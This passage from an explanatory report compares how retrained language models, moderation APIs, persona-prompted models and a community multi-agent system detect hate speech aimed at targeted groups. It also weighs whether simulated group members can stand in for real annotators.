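Before retraining, Llama made about 239 mistakes and had an F1 of 0.647, so it caught about 219 toxic posts. The table is based on the assumptions that F1 refers to toxic posts and that 40% of the test posts were toxic, as in the whole dataset.

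| Model | Accuracy | Toxic posts caught, of about 268 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before retraining | 64.3% | 219 | 18% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after retraining | 75.2% | 211 | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B, before retraining | 65.8% | 210 | 22% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B, after retraining | 74.7% | 209 | 22% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 251 | 6% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 135 | 50% | 19% |
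| OpenAI Moderation API | 63.6% | 58 | 78% | 8% |
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 36 | 87% | 11% |

By this estimate, retraining hardly changed how many toxic posts the two models caught, and the gain in accuracy came from flagging far fewer harmless posts. The retrained models missed far fewer toxic posts than the moderation tools, but they had also done so before retraining. Perspective's miss rate also depends on the high threshold of 0.7 that Suvarna and colleagues chose.

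Llama's accuracy depended only slightly on whose labels it learned from. It reached 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with both groups' labels combined, and 75.2% with members' labels. The last two differ by about two posts out of 669. Even outsiders' labels produced eight of the eleven points gained, so most of the improvement came from training on this kind of post, whoever labelled it.

The retrained Llama also did somewhat better on other datasets. Its F1 rose from 70.1 to 74.2 on ToxiGen groups not seen in training, and from 74.3 to 76.0 on a test of Facebook's content rules. The improvement therefore isn't limited to the eight groups. However, those test sets don't have labels from the targeted groups, so the results don't show whether the model matched other communities' judgements.

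### Telling a language model to answer as a member

Simulating members of targeted groups would cost much less than recruiting them. In *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025) simulated members with personas, which are identities that a language model is prompted to adopt. They compared personas from the targeted group with personas from outside it, such as a Muslim with a Catholic, on 1,200 ToxiGen posts about six groups.

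The short prompt only stated an identity and asked the model to label hate speech. For the detailed prompt, software searched Wikipedia for subjects related to the post and used the results to invent a character with a biography and beliefs. One character was Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a rural Catholic wary of immigration. The table shows the share of hateful posts that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash missed.

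| Target | No persona | Short, member | Short, outsider | Detailed, member | Detailed, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 33% | 42% | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Mexicans | 62% | 70% | 73% | 47% | 46% |
| Muslims | 48% | 59% | 61% | 60% | 70% |
| Jews | 50% | 60% | 60% | 52% | 62% |
| LGBTQ people | 60% | 65% | 75% | 37% | 32% |
| Women | 46% | 60% | 69% | 32% | 50% |

With short prompts, the member personas missed less hate than the outsider personas for five groups and the same amount for Jews. Some gaps were tiny, such as two posts out of 90 for Black people. Gemini missed less hate about every group when it had no persona. Gajewska and colleagues write that results without a persona usually fell between those of members and outsiders, but their figures for these prompts contradict this.

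The detailed member personas missed less hate speech than the plain prompt for four groups and more for Muslims and Jews. But a detailed outsider persona missed less than the detailed member persona for Black people, Mexicans and LGBTQ people, and a white persona missed the least anti-Black hate. The background information may therefore have helped more than the identity.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did not show the same pattern. Its detailed Black persona missed 57% of anti-Black hate and its white persona missed 60%. For Jews, both personas missed 79%. A platform that relied on such personas could protect the same group considerably better or worse after changing the underlying model.

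### Consulting a community agent

This research group's next system, described in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026), uses two language-model agents, which are programs with separate instructions that exchange messages. Both run on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A moderator agent first labels a post and indicates whether it needs advice. If it does, the software generates five Wikipedia searches about the targeted group and uses the pages to build a "community agent". The community agent outputs its assessment, and the moderator agent then makes the final decision.

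The researchers compared the system with three kinds of prompt on 600 ToxiGen posts, 100 for each of six groups. One kind had only instructions, another included examples, and the third included a request for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the share of hateful posts missed.

| Target | Instructions only | With examples | Step-by-step reasoning | With community agent | Moderator agent alone |
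|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 25% | 18% | 18% | 20% | 36% |
| Asian people | 78% | 60% | 46% | 32% | 61% |
| Jews | 65% | 50% | 54% | 25% | 53% |
| Muslims | 67% | 48% | 44% | 21% | 67% |
| Women | 55% | 57% | 41% | 29% | 72% |
| LGBTQ people | 57% | 59% | 41% | 23% | 100% |
| Average | 58% | 49% | 41% | 25% | 65% |

On average, the system caught 75% of the hate, compared with 42 to 59% for the prompts, and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless posts. This was the clearest reduction in missed hate in any of these trials, because it didn't depend on flagging many more harmless posts. Gajewska and colleagues say their system had the highest detection rate for every group, but two of the prompts did slightly better on anti-Black hate.

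Without community agents, the moderator agent caught no hate against LGBTQ people, while the simplest prompt caught 43% using the same underlying model. The moderator agent's instructions allowed it to answer "unsure" and ask for help, so without that help it may have been unable to decide. Comparing the full system with the other prompts is fairer, because comparing it with the moderator agent alone may exaggerate what the community agents added.

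Even that comparison doesn't show that a community's perspective made the difference, because the full system also had extra information and a second opinion. A better test would give the same Wikipedia pages to an agent with no assigned identity, especially since detailed outsider personas had done well in the earlier study. The system still missed "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?", which dismisses other inequalities without openly insulting anyone.

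### Whether a simulated member can stand in for a real one

A language model has never lived as a member of the group its persona represents, but the simulation could still be useful if it predicted what real members would say. Researchers have therefore compared models' predictions with real annotators' labels.

Demographic details in a prompt seem to help language models little and can make their predictions worse. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* gave three fairly small, older language models the demographics of real annotators and asked for each person's label on posts from two datasets. In five of the six tests, the AUC was lower than with the text alone. Qwen2 7B, for example, fell from 0.770 to 0.762 on hate speech and from 0.661 to 0.639 on offensive language. Models that the researchers trained on annotators' labels generally did better with demographics, but in the main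 comparison the gain on hate speech was at most 0.006. It reached 0.013 in another test, where annotators had disagreed little about the training posts and a lot about the test posts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, tested nine prompted models on three datasets of offensive language. Adding an annotator's full demographic profile raised the average balanced accuracy for individual labels from 0.587 to 0.589. Asking the models to reason about the profile gave 0.588. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on the same post, and two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

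Predictions for groups improved more. The correlation between predicted and actual group averages rose from 0.27 to 0.30 when the models reasoned about demographics. Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing each person's label into three parts:

label = general view of the post + effect of demographics + individual difference

If individual differences are independent with variance σ², their average across n people has variance σ²/n. With 25 people, the standard deviation of that average is a fifth of one person's, so a small effect of demographics is easier to detect. A model might therefore predict a group's average opinion better than any one member's. But a correlation of 0.30 is still low, and an average can hide the judgements of the few members who recognise a particular code.

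Irrelevant details in a persona can also change how a model labels hate speech. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four language models personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types, a popular way of sorting people into 16 categories. Across three hate-speech datasets, the models' labels varied between personas and differed from the correct labels. Since personality type can change a model's labels, a difference between Muslim and Catholic personas isn't enough to show that the model has captured a Muslim perspective.

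The objection applies less to *Jury Learning*, which predicts real people's ratings and can compare its predictions with the ratings those people gave. An invented character has no such ratings. In both studies by Gajewska and colleagues, the correct answers came from ToxiGen's crowd workers, so even the community agents' 75% shows only that they found what those workers considered hateful. *ModelCitizens* has community members' own labels for many ToxiGen statements, which researchers could use to test whether a community agent agrees with the community more often than a plain prompt does.
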